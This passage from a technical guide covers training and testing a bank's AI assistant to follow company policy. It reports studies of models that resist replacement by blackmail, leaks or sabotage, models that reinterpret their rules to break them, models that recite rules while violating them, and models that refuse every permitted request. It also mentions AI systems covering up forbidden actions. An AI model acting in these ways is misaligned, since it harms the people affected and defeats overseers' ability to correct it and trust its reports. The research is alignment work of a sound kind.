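The rejected answers should be mistakes that the bank's own assistant would make. Choi's team sorted failed answers to disguised requests into three types. A direct violation gives the forbidden content. A hybrid begins with a refusal but then helps anyway, and an indirect violation gives information that achieves the same end. Direct violations made up 80% to 83% of failures in open-weight models, while hybrids made up 61% to 65% of failures in proprietary models. A bank tuning an open model will probably need mostly direct violations as rejected answers, but it should sample its own model's answers first.

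The opposite mistake, refusing everything, needs pairs as well. For the two rules, the pairs could be:

| | Terms rule: "Just guess the penalty" | Investment rule: fee and suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Gives the published £40 and its conditions | Gives the fee, declines to judge suitability, offers an adviser |
| Rejected: gives the forbidden content | "Probably about £50" | Gives the fee and says the fund is a good choice for retirement |
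| Rejected: blanket refusal | "I can't discuss penalties" | "I can't discuss investments" |
| Rejected: refusal, then the content | "I can't guess, but it's usually around £50" | "I can't give advice, but most people your age choose this fund" |

A model can learn to refuse permitted requests if its training data has too few comparisons in which a refusal is ranked low. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI model trained on human comparisons that at first refused every permitted request in the evaluation. The team had asked labellers for varied answers, but the comparisons for permitted requests still included too few low-ranked refusals.

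If the preferred answer and the rejected hybrid answer both start with "I can't give advice, but", the probabilities of those shared tokens cancel in the DPO loss, and the training signal depends only on what follows. This is useful because the advice is the only thing wrong with the rejected answer. But training on such similar answers risks likelihood displacement, so the bank should keep the added instruction-tuning term.

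Once the assistant is in use, its real failures can supply new preference pairs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, did this with a customer-service system in production. Separate software holds the business rules and gives the language model the ones that apply, along with retrieved help articles. The model then chooses an article to answer from, asks a question or hands over to staff. Reviewers trace each failure to its cause, and only the model's wrong choices become preference pairs. After DPO on these pairs, accuracy on 200 held-out conversations rose from 86.5% to 90.5%, a gain of only eight conversations, so chance could explain much of it. Sorting failures by cause is still worth copying, because training the model to choose better can't fix a search that didn't find the right article.

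### Scoring answers with rules

With OpenAI's rule-based rewards, part of each answer's score in reinforcement learning comes directly from the policy. Mu and colleagues developed them partly because labellers fill gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. In one experiment, some labellers favoured answers that gave people at risk of self-harm a US hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

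The method splits the policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "judges the user". The team then writes down which combinations are ideal, less good and unacceptable. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the ordinary reward model's score $r$:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

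To choose the weights, the team had a model write four answers to each prompt, with a known order of quality. For a prompt the model should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. For each pair with a better answer $y_b$ and a worse one $y_w$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;1+R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_b)\big)$$

which reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least 1.

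Suppose the bank's reward model has learned that customers like advice. The weights below are 1 for stating the fee, −5 for recommending an investment and −1 for refusing everything:

| Answer | Reward model | States fee | Recommends | Refuses everything | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee, no recommendation | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Blanket refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Fee and a recommendation | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2.2 |
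| Refusal, then a recommendation | 1.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3.7 |

The reward model alone would have ranked the forbidden answers highest. With the rules added, the ranking is correct and every gap that matters is larger than 1. For the terms rule, the statements could be "gives the published figure", "gives any other figure" and "leaves out a condition". A program could check the figures.

*RubricArmor* (2026) scores an answer by the share of criteria it passes, without weighting them. With these three criteria, the answer that gives the fee and a recommendation would score higher than the blanket refusal, because it passes two criteria and the refusal passes one.

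In human evaluations, Mu's model avoided disallowed content in 97.3% of answers and avoided unnecessary refusals in 97.0% of cases. A model trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7%. Mu's model was therefore slightly less safe but refused unnecessarily far less often, a trade-off a bank might not want for its investment rule. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to refine the grader's instructions. The method needs a capable grader, since the largest model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%.

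### Training the model to reason over the policy

In the methods so far, the policy decides which answers are good, but the model being trained may never see its text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the text itself, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt, and have the model write its reasoning and an answer to each request.
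3. Use a reward model that can read the policy to remove poor examples.
4. Delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on what remains, including the reasoning.
5. Run reinforcement learning, with the same kind of reward model scoring the answers.

The prompts in step 4 no longer contain the policy, but the reasoning still refers to it, so the model has to learn to recall the relevant rules. For the customer asking about the share fund, the reasoning would apply the terms rule to the fee and the investment rule to suitability, so the answer should state the fee but decline to advise on suitability. For the neighbour's £25, the reasoning would rely only on the published table.

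OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while also refusing fewer harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in many ways besides this method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policy text contributed. Some separate support comes from *Scaling Policy Compliance Assessment in Language Models with Policy Reasoning Traces* (Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025), which found that generated chains of reasoning over policy clauses made models better at judging compliance with health privacy and data protection rules, and at citing the right clause. However, judging compliance is an easier task to define than talking to a customer.

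An organization without a strong reasoning model can train a weaker model on reasoning and answers written by a stronger one, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) does. The bank could do this with an open model if the assistant has time to reason before each reply. The bank should keep the policy in the system prompt during use, since a model that relies on what it learned in training may follow an outdated version.

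### Whether the training carries over to a new company

Choi and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to follow company rules in general. They took 4,121 requests from seven of their eight fictional companies, paired them with answers that had fully complied with the policy, and trained LoRA adapters on two small models for three passes. They then tested the models on the eighth company, a telecoms provider:

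| Requests | Qwen2.5 7B, before → after | Gemma 3 4B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain permitted | 96.7% → 96.7% | 100% → 86.7% |
| Borderline permitted | 85.7% → 89.5% | 87.6% → 94.3% |
| Plain prohibited | 24.0% → 71.7% | 28.0% → 60.0% |
| Disguised prohibited | 0% → 60.5% | 0% → 62.2% |

The training examples contained nothing about the telecoms provider's rules, so the models must have learned something more general than seven sets of rules. Most likely they learned to follow the prohibitions in a system prompt. This is encouraging for a bank that expects to edit its policy, because the skill should still apply when a rule is reworded. The training also improved results on borderline permitted requests, which the filter in COMPASS did not.

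The requests for all eight companies came from the same procedure, so the test shows transfer to a new industry but not to a new style of question. Because COMPASS scores refusals strictly, some of the gain may come from models learning to refuse requests they had previously answered harmlessly. Gemma's drop on plain permitted requests amounts to four of 30 questions, which is a small sample but a bad sign for ordinary customers. Nearly 40% of responses to disguised requests still failed.

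### What policy text added at Xiaohongshu

SIRF, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, is a more direct test of putting a particular company's policy into a model's weights. It labels an account risky, benign or borderline based on the account's profile, posts and other signals, and outputs only that label.

Wu and colleagues first continued the model's pretraining on about 70 million tokens, most of which other models had written from the company's policies. For each policy, a model described the main concepts, wrote cases that did and did not qualify for exemptions, and rewrote the policy in five genres for four kinds of reader, including moderators and users appealing a decision. The largest part of the data was reasoning about real accounts, which covered signs of risk, possible exemptions and a verdict. The team then tuned the model on 40,989 labelled accounts, and gave a comparison model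 the same tuning without the policy pretraining.

The main measure was recall at 95% precision. The team set the threshold so that at least 95% of the accounts labelled risky really were, and counted the share of all risky accounts caught:

| Extra pretraining | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|
| None | 56.2% |
| Text from the same field, without the policies | 55.7% |
| Descriptions and rewrites of the policies | 64.6% |
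| Reasoning about accounts | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.3% |

The test had 596 risky accounts, so the full training caught about 90 more of them. Training on text about fraud with no policy content didn't help, which is good evidence that the improvement came from the policies and not just from additional text about fraud.

But the gain depends heavily on the threshold. At 90% precision, recall rose only from 83.4% to 84.7%, and on a second test set with equal numbers of each type of account, it rose from 78.1% to 79.5%. The model also became worse at following instructions and more overconfident, and its recall for benign accounts at 95% precision fell from 27.3% to 20.1%. It still relied on having the policy in its prompt. Shortening that text by 13%, while keeping every rule, cut recall for risky accounts from 71.3% to 66.9%.

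Weaker instruction-following would be a serious fault in the bank's assistant, but it matters little in a model that only outputs a label. The bank should therefore train the assistant on ordinary example answers and preference pairs, and consider SIRF's approach for the filter that checks its answers. FinGuard is a closer precedent for that filter because it reads conversations. Dou and colleagues trained it on examples generated from 3,120 regulatory documents. On a test labelled by financial experts, it scored 85.4 out of 100 for detecting violations in answers, on a measure that combines precision and recall. A general-purpose model about fifty times its size scored 64.1. In 2.9% of the test cases, the question was harmless and only the answer broke a rule.

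## Teaching the reasons behind the rules

The bank now has example answers and preference pairs for both of its rules, but any set of examples fits more than one rule. Suppose 300 of them decline to recommend one of the bank's funds. A model could learn the intended rule from these, or it could learn a different rule that fits them equally well. The candidates differ only on questions that the examples leave out:

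| Rule the model might learn | "Should I buy gold?" | "Which of your savings accounts is best for a house deposit?" | "What does your share fund charge?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend investments (intended) | Declines | Answers | Answers |
| Don't promote the bank's own products | Answers | Declines | Answers |
| Don't discuss anything that can lose value | Declines | Answers | Declines |

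Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of the problem. If $A$ and $B$ are two rules and $D$ is the set of examples, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

When both rules predict the examples equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the outcome depends on how strongly the model leaned toward each rule before tuning. The bank can add examples where the rules give different answers, such as the question about gold. It can also try to change the model's initial leaning by training it on explanations of why the rule exists. Training a neural network only loosely resembles this calculation, but the calculation helps explain when reasons work and when a few examples override them.

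### OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave; OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes testing models on clauses that "impose constraints on model behavior". Each test prompt targets one clause, and the evaluation checks whether the answer complies with it.

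Anthropic's first constitution, from 2022, was a list of principles. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a text that *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as a thorough explanation of the company's intentions and the reasons for them. Amanda Askell, the new constitution's primary author, told Valentine (2026) in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that it is meant to explain to Claude what matters, so that the model can use good judgement in difficult cases.

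In its constitution, Anthropic argues against relying on rules because they "often fail to anticipate every situation" and can do harm when a model applies them rigidly (quoted in Sibarium, 2026, *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*). Anthropic still kept a few absolute prohibitions, including one on creating biological weapons. It also acknowledges in *Claude’s Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

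The disagreement is partly about generalization. A model taught that the bank avoids investment advice because a suitable choice depends on a customer's debts, income and plans can infer that the rule covers gold. But it may also infer exceptions, for example when a customer has just listed those details. More detailed rules would prevent that exception only if somebody had anticipated it.

### Documents first, examples second

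*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026) proposed teaching a model the reasons before the examples. A developer writes a specification of the intended behaviour and has a language model generate many varied documents that discuss it. The developer then continues the target model's text-prediction training on those documents before tuning it on example conversations. SIRF, Xiaohongshu's account classifier, also learned from generated policy documents, but Li and colleagues were interested in how the documents change what a model learns from its later examples.

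One experiment tested this with conversations that expressed cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. These preferences could come from valuing affordable things, from valuing American things, or simply from tastes in cheese. One copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model was first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American culture. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations.

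The first copy came to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. Copies that read the documents but skipped the cheese conversations showed weaker versions of these values. So the documents seemed to give the examples a meaning they lacked on their own.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They wanted to separate this effect from a simpler one, in which reading about American values makes a model more pro-American whatever it trains on next. If $T$ is the strength of the value, and the two entries in brackets say whether the model had the documents and the cheese examples, the combined effect is

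$$T(\text{yes},\text{yes})-T(\text{no},\text{yes})-T(\text{yes},\text{no})+T(\text{no},\text{no})$$

This measure is positive if the documents have a larger effect when the examples follow them. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginally positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest effect for American values (0.160) and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo had the reverse. Each result came from a single training run, but the effect looks much less dependable than the original experiment suggested.

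### The agent tests

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it. The model can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The specification explained why fear of being shut down distorts judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were single chat exchanges with no email or tools.

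The baseline was the imitation stage of deliberative alignment, in which the model trains on answers with written reasoning about the policy. Baines and colleagues later measured the released models again:

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B, original → remeasured | Qwen3 32B, original → remeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% → 67.4% | 54% → 50.9% |
| Examples with reasoning (baseline) | 48% → 47.9% | 14% → 14.0% |
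| Documents, then examples | 5% → 3.3% | 7% → 10.7% |

The figures are average rates of harmful behaviour. The large improvement on Qwen2.5 mostly persisted in the second measurement. On Qwen3, most of the improvement came from the examples, and the documents added a further 7 points in the first measurement and about 3 in the second.

Training on 41 million tokens of documents also let Li's team match the baseline's results with fewer examples, about a tenth as many on Qwen3 and a fortieth as many on Qwen2.5. When they gave Qwen3 many more examples with reasoning, the baseline caught up and both approaches came close to zero. Documents may therefore be most useful to an organization that can't write tens of thousands of good examples, and the bank probably can't. Like the bank's model, the starting models had already gone through instruction tuning.

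### Reasons or more detailed rules

Li and colleagues then used the method to compare specifications. All three versions contained the same five rules. One had only the rules, another added the reasons behind each rule, and a third divided each rule into many subrules, at the same length as the version with reasons. The amounts of training data were equal. For the bank's investment rule, the versions might be:

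| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | Do not recommend investments. |
| With the reason | Do not recommend investments. Whether one suits a customer depends on their debts, income and plans, and a chat can't establish these reliably. An adviser has to check them first. |
| With subrules | Do not recommend investments. Do not call a fund a good choice, mention which funds are popular, or suggest how to divide savings between funds. |

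Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the rules alone. They differed most clearly in what Li's team call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own rules to justify breaking them. With the rules alone, this occurred in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3. Subrules lowered the rates to 12% and 2%, and reasons lowered them to 2% and 0%.

A bank assistant might misuse the rule about publishing terms by deciding that it must present the share fund's past returns as a reason to buy. A policy that explains the rule's purpose makes that reading harder to justify. The experiment covers one subject and one family of models, so it doesn't show which company's approach is better. The bank can write both reasons and subrules, and the results give it grounds to do so.

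### A few contrary examples can undo the documents

In September 2026, Baines and colleagues tested how well midtraining on such documents holds up when the tuning data is imperfect. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk can follow a charter, which ranks the crews by fixed rules such as who has had fewer voyages this year, or it can choose the cheapest crew. They trained one set of models on documents about clerks who follow the charter and a control set on unrelated text.

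Both sets then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. In another condition, the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with assignments where the two disagreed and the clerk took the cheapest crew. The test used only assignments where they disagreed. These are the shares in which GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter:

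| Documents | All examples fit both rules | 2% of examples favour price |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% |
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% |

The documents added 53 percentage points when the examples were neutral, but only 8 with 164 contrary examples. Training on five times as much document text raised that gain to 12. Examples favouring the charter also counteracted documents about profit-seeking clerks. After training on those documents, the model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% when 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

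Bayes' rule makes this less surprising. The other 8,028 examples fit both rules, so they don't change the odds. If each contrary example is only 1.1 times as likely under the price rule as under the charter, 164 of them multiply the odds in favor of the price rule by $1.1^{164}$, or about 6 million. Even if the documents had made the charter a thousand times more likely at the start, the price rule would still end up more likely. The contrary examples were also the only tuning data about what to do when the rules conflict, so it was arguably reasonable for the model to follow them.

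The bank should worry more about how well the damage was hidden. The model now mostly chose the cheapest crew, but its answers still stated the charter's rules correctly and expressed a preference for following rules over maximizing profit about as often as those of the model that followed the charter. An assistant could likewise explain the bank's investment rule perfectly and still break it when recommending funds.

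The same team added contrary examples to the agent tests, with a milder result. When 2% of the examples were contrary, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful behaviour rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. When 20% were contrary, the rate reached 67%, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its starting rate only when 80% were contrary. The documents therefore offered some protection, but much less than a developer would want to rely on.

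### Rules that no example demonstrates

A company might hope to demonstrate a few rules in tuning examples and teach the rest through documents. Baines and colleagues tested this with seven of the charter's rules. The documents covered all seven, but the tuning examples demonstrated only five. This time every example followed the charter.

The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents. The documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B. These are real gains, but a rule is of little use to a bank if the model follows it only half the time.

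Part of the gain came from demonstrations in the documents. About half of the documents worked through a specific case, such as a memo showing which of four crews should have got a voyage and why. Compliance fell when the team replaced these cases with general descriptions for the two undemonstrated rules. In a related test on Gemma 3 12B with neutral examples, the usual documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while documents without worked cases raised it only to 37%.

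A second invented setting gave a worse result. The team wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language, then tuned models on examples that demonstrated four of its rules. As the models got better at those four, they used four other rules from the documents less often. In a later run that included reinforcement learning, use of the undemonstrated rules rose to only about 20%, while the demonstrated ones passed 70%.

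These tests may be unusually hard for the method because the rules are largely arbitrary. Under one charter rule that the demonstrations didn't cover, if crews are still tied after two comparisons, the one with more deferrals this quarter goes first. No general principle would lead a model to that answer. A ban on investment advice follows more naturally from its reason, so documents might teach it more effectively. Most of the results also come from a single training run each, and the leading developers may have better methods than the published ones. But company policies contain many arbitrary procedures, such as which team handles a complaint, and these tests are the best evidence available for that kind of rule.

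### Whether the effect survives later training

Developers often run reinforcement learning after these stages, and the evidence is mixed on whether the documents' effect lasts. In March 2026, OpenAI reported an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, describing AIs that behave well in difficult situations. It trained a second copy on the same amount of text about AIs that behave badly, and gave a third neither set. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

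On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order, although the gaps were small. On most chat tests, including compliance with the Model Spec, the copies that had read about good and bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On agent tests, the three averages were statistically indistinguishable. OpenAI concluded that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training. But the documents were about fictional AIs and didn't explain the Model Spec, so the experiment is weak evidence about teaching a model the reasons for its own rules.

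Anthropic got a more encouraging result in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small Claude model on documents about the constitution and then ran reinforcement learning. The advantage lasted throughout. Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, which pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers to reasoning tasks, which had little to do with its documents. That difference may explain much of the disagreement between the two results.

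Baines and colleagues found an intermediate result when they replaced the neutral examples with reinforcement learning on the same voyages. The charter documents made a difference of only about 8 points when the model answered without written reasoning. When it reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

### Putting the reasons in the answers

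Kutasov's team also compared ways of writing the examples, which is probably the most useful part of their work for a bank. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The team first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar situations in which the model did nothing wrong, but harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

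They then regenerated the answers with extra system prompt instructions asking for openness and respect for rules, and deleted those instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the model made the same decisions but discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%. The team use "reasoning" to mean the explanation visible to the user, so this method also works for models that don't write hidden reasoning before they answer.

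A third dataset worked at least as well, though it was far smaller and hardly resembled the tests. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations cut the rate of harmful behaviour to around 1%. The resulting model also did best on a broader audit, whereas training on near copies of the tests had improved the test scores without improving the audit results much. The effect depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the team skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%.

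Documents alone helped less than the best examples. A large set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The constitution doesn't discuss that scenario directly, so the model must have generalized, but only partly, as with the charter rules that were not demonstrated.

Anthropic used these methods on its models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and Kutasov and colleagues credit them with much of the improvement in behaviour. They also warn that the methods don't replace good rewards in reinforcement learning. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but Lindsey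 works at Anthropic and has seen how these methods perform in its production models. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

### What the bank should do

The bank should explain its rules and also demonstrate every one of them. Explaining them takes little work, because a compliance officer can just add a sentence or two to each clause. The model that drafts the example answers can then include the reason where it would help a customer: "I can't say whether the fund would suit you, because that depends on your debts and on when you'll need the money. An adviser can go through that with you."

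The full rules and their reasons should also stay in the system prompt, rather than being replaced by an instruction such as "Follow the bank's investment policy." Baines and colleagues found that reminding a trained model to follow the charter by name made no significant difference, but writing out the rules did.

The bank can count the demonstrations it has for each clause. Every clause needs some in which the intended rule and a plausible wrong one lead to different answers, like the questions about gold and the house deposit. Kutasov and colleagues also found that varied system prompts and tool descriptions improved results, even when the model didn't need the tools. The bank's demonstrations should therefore include the account tools and retrieved documents that the assistant will have once deployed.

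Contradictory examples are worth searching for separately. In a set of 2,000, 2% is only 40 examples, and one careless writer who often mentions that a fund is popular could produce that many. A model acting as judge can look for them if it checks every answer against every clause, including answers written for a different rule.

Midtraining on documents is optional for a policy with two lasting rules. By the rule of thumb used for LIMA's run, one pass over 41 million tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model would take one processor only five to six hours. Generating and checking that much text is more work, and the bank would have to repeat it when the policy changes. If the bank does try midtraining, it should include worked cases in the documents and tune on the examples afterwards.

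## Testing the tuned model and keeping it in line

The bank needs an acceptance test to decide whether customers may use the tuned assistant. The test is a fixed set of requests, with pass marks that the bank chooses before it sees any results. Running the same test later shows whether the assistant still behaves as it did at release.

### What the test contains

The bank should run the same test on the tuned model and the model it started from, using the same system prompt, retrieved documents and sampling settings. If only the tuned model gets the latest prompt, the bank can't tell whether the prompt or the tuning helped. The bank should then test the complete product, filters included, because that is what customers will use.

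No test request, or close rewrite of one, may appear in the training data. The two sets can easily overlap when a model writes both from the same policy clauses. To prevent this, the bank can assign each situation to either training or testing before the model writes any requests. For example, it could reserve every request about an inheritance for the test. It should also add real customer questions to the test.

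Requests that involve several rules should make up a large share of the test set. In the 1,000 real exchanges that Liu and colleagues examined, such requests accounted for 79.3% of all errors. Long conversations need their own test set. In Varshney and colleagues' adversarial conversations, most violations occurred by the fourth turn, so their limit of seven turns is probably long enough.

Two scores cover most of the test. A violation is an answer with forbidden content, such as a recommendation or a wrong penalty. An omission is an answer that lacks something the rules require, and refusing a permitted request counts as one. The bank might set these thresholds:

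| Test set | Size | Score | Most failures allowed | What a pass shows, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain permitted | 300 | Omissions | 8 | True rate below 5% |
| Borderline permitted | 300 | Omissions | 20 | Below 10% |
| Plain prohibited | 300 | Violations | 0 | Below 1% |
| Disguised prohibited | 300 | Violations | 8 | Below 5% |
| Several rules | 300 | Either | 20 | Below 10% |
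| Seven-turn conversations | 100 | Any violation | 4 | Below 10% |
| General abilities | 1,000 or more | Drop from the starting model | – | Drop smaller than 3 points |

The bank should also run the tests for sycophancy, length and other side effects. The tuned model should break the rules clearly less often than the starting model. If it doesn't, the bank should keep using the prompt and avoid the work of maintaining a tuned model.

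### How many trials a claim needs

If the true violation rate is $v$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ trials is $(1-v)^n$. With 300 trials, this chance falls to 5% when

$$v=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.99\%$$

If a model makes no recommendations in 300 test questions about investments, the true rate could still be nearly 1%, at 95% confidence. At 100,000 investment questions a year, that would be almost 1,000 recommendations. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 trials without a recommendation.

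When there are some violations, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. With an observed rate $\hat p$ and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 15 violations in 300 trials, the observed rate is 5% and the confidence interval runs from about 3% to 8%. Two versions of the assistant that score 4% and 6% on such a test may well be equally good.

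Strict thresholds also reject good models. If a test allows no violations in 300 trials, an assistant with a true violation rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of failing. Allowing three violations in 773 trials proves the same 1% limit and raises that assistant's chance of passing from 22% to about 46%.

Testing several versions raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. A version with a true failure rate of exactly 1% passes a 300-trial test about 5% of the time, but if the bank tests ten such versions, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The bank should use one set of requests to choose between versions and reserve another for testing the final candidate.

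It is better for the bank to write 300 different questions than to ask 30 questions ten times each. If the results for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers from the repeated questions give only about as much information as 55 independent answers.

For the comparison with the starting model, the bank should give both models the same requests and count only those where the results differ. If tuning fixes $b$ answers and breaks $c$ of them, then

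$$\text{improvement}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad\text{standard error}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

With 500 requests, 30 fixed and 12 broken, the improvement is 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 6.1.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A test of this size produces thousands of answers, so a model will probably judge most of them. Suppose it catches a share $s$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of good answers. The rate it reports is

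$$p=s\,v+f\,(1-v)$$

If 5% of answers are violations, a judge that catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of good answers will flag $0.7\times5\%+0.02\times95\%=5.4\%$ of all answers. This is close to the true rate only because the errors nearly cancel. In 1,000 answers, the judge misses 15 of the 50 violations and wrongly flags 19 good answers. The same judge would flag 2.7% of answers if the true rate were 1%, and 15.6% if it were 20%.

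Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

$$v=\frac{p-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.054-0.02}{0.7-0.02}=5\%$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation for model judges. The bank has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from answers that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include it. With $m_b$ labelled violations and $m_g$ labelled good answers, the variance is approximately

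$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+v^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_b}+(1-v)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_g}}{(s-f)^2}$$

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 answers, and staff have labelled 100 violations and 200 good answers. The corrected rate is then 5%, plus or minus 3.5 points. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the range is 0.8% to 8.4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from $f$, because nearly all the answers are good and a small error in $f$ affects every one of them. Labelling 1,000 good answers instead of 200 would cut the margin to 2.5 points.

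Overall agreement with people is a poor guide to which judge to use. Liu and colleagues compared five judges with human labels on 200 answers, of which 115 were wrong. The last column applies the formula to a test in which 5% of answers are wrong:

| Judge | Agreement | Wrong answers missed | Good answers flagged | Reported rate if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 5.9% |
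| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.5% | 30.4% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.0% | 13.9% | 11.8% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 16.5% | 22.4% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0.0% | 44.7% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.5 would be a very poor scorer here, but it would be useful for screening answers, since it missed no violations and people could clear its false alarms. Whichever judge it uses, the bank should have staff read every flagged answer in the sets where it allows few failures. This review removes false flags but doesn't catch violations the judge missed. If the judge catches 70% of violations, the bank needs 427 clean trials instead of 299 to show a violation rate below 1%.

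The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on both models' answers. Tuning changes an assistant's style, and a polite refusal followed by advice may be harder to catch than plain advice. The labelled answers should therefore come from both models.

### Two agreement figures that can't be compared

Varshney and colleagues report a kappa of 0.51 between their judge and people, and 0.73 between the two people. Choi and colleagues report that their COMPASS judge agreed with a person 95.4% of the time. The second judge looks far better, but the two figures use different scales. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

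$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

PBSuite balanced its sample so that the judge had called half the answers violations, which makes the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, 50% however the people voted. A kappa of 0.51 therefore means raw agreement of about 75%.

That still leaves a gap of 20 points, and the choice of which answers to check probably explains much of it. The PBSuite sample had only 26 answers, all from the strongest model in the study under its hardest attacks. With so few answers, the raw agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 89%. The human reviewers dismissed some of the violations the judge had flagged because the answer contained only generic or fictional information. The COMPASS check covered one fictional organization (a city government) and included all four kinds of request, some of which were plainly permitted and easy to score.

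COMPASS also used a single annotator, so it did not measure how often two people would agree. The 95.4% agreement is for the combined score, which depends heavily on spotting refusals. Agreement on whether an answer followed the policy, which is closer to the bank's question, was 89.7%. Neither study can replace a check on the bank's own answers.

### BMMS: testing against published documents

A bank must also follow rules it did not write. In *BMMS*, published in November, Rhodes and Singer (2026) describe a way to turn any document containing such rules into a test. They extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 documents, including financial conduct rules, AI laws, OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution. Three models voted on whether an assistant could keep or break each obligation in a single response or tool call, and 489 obligations passed this filter. After further exclusions, 397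 remained.

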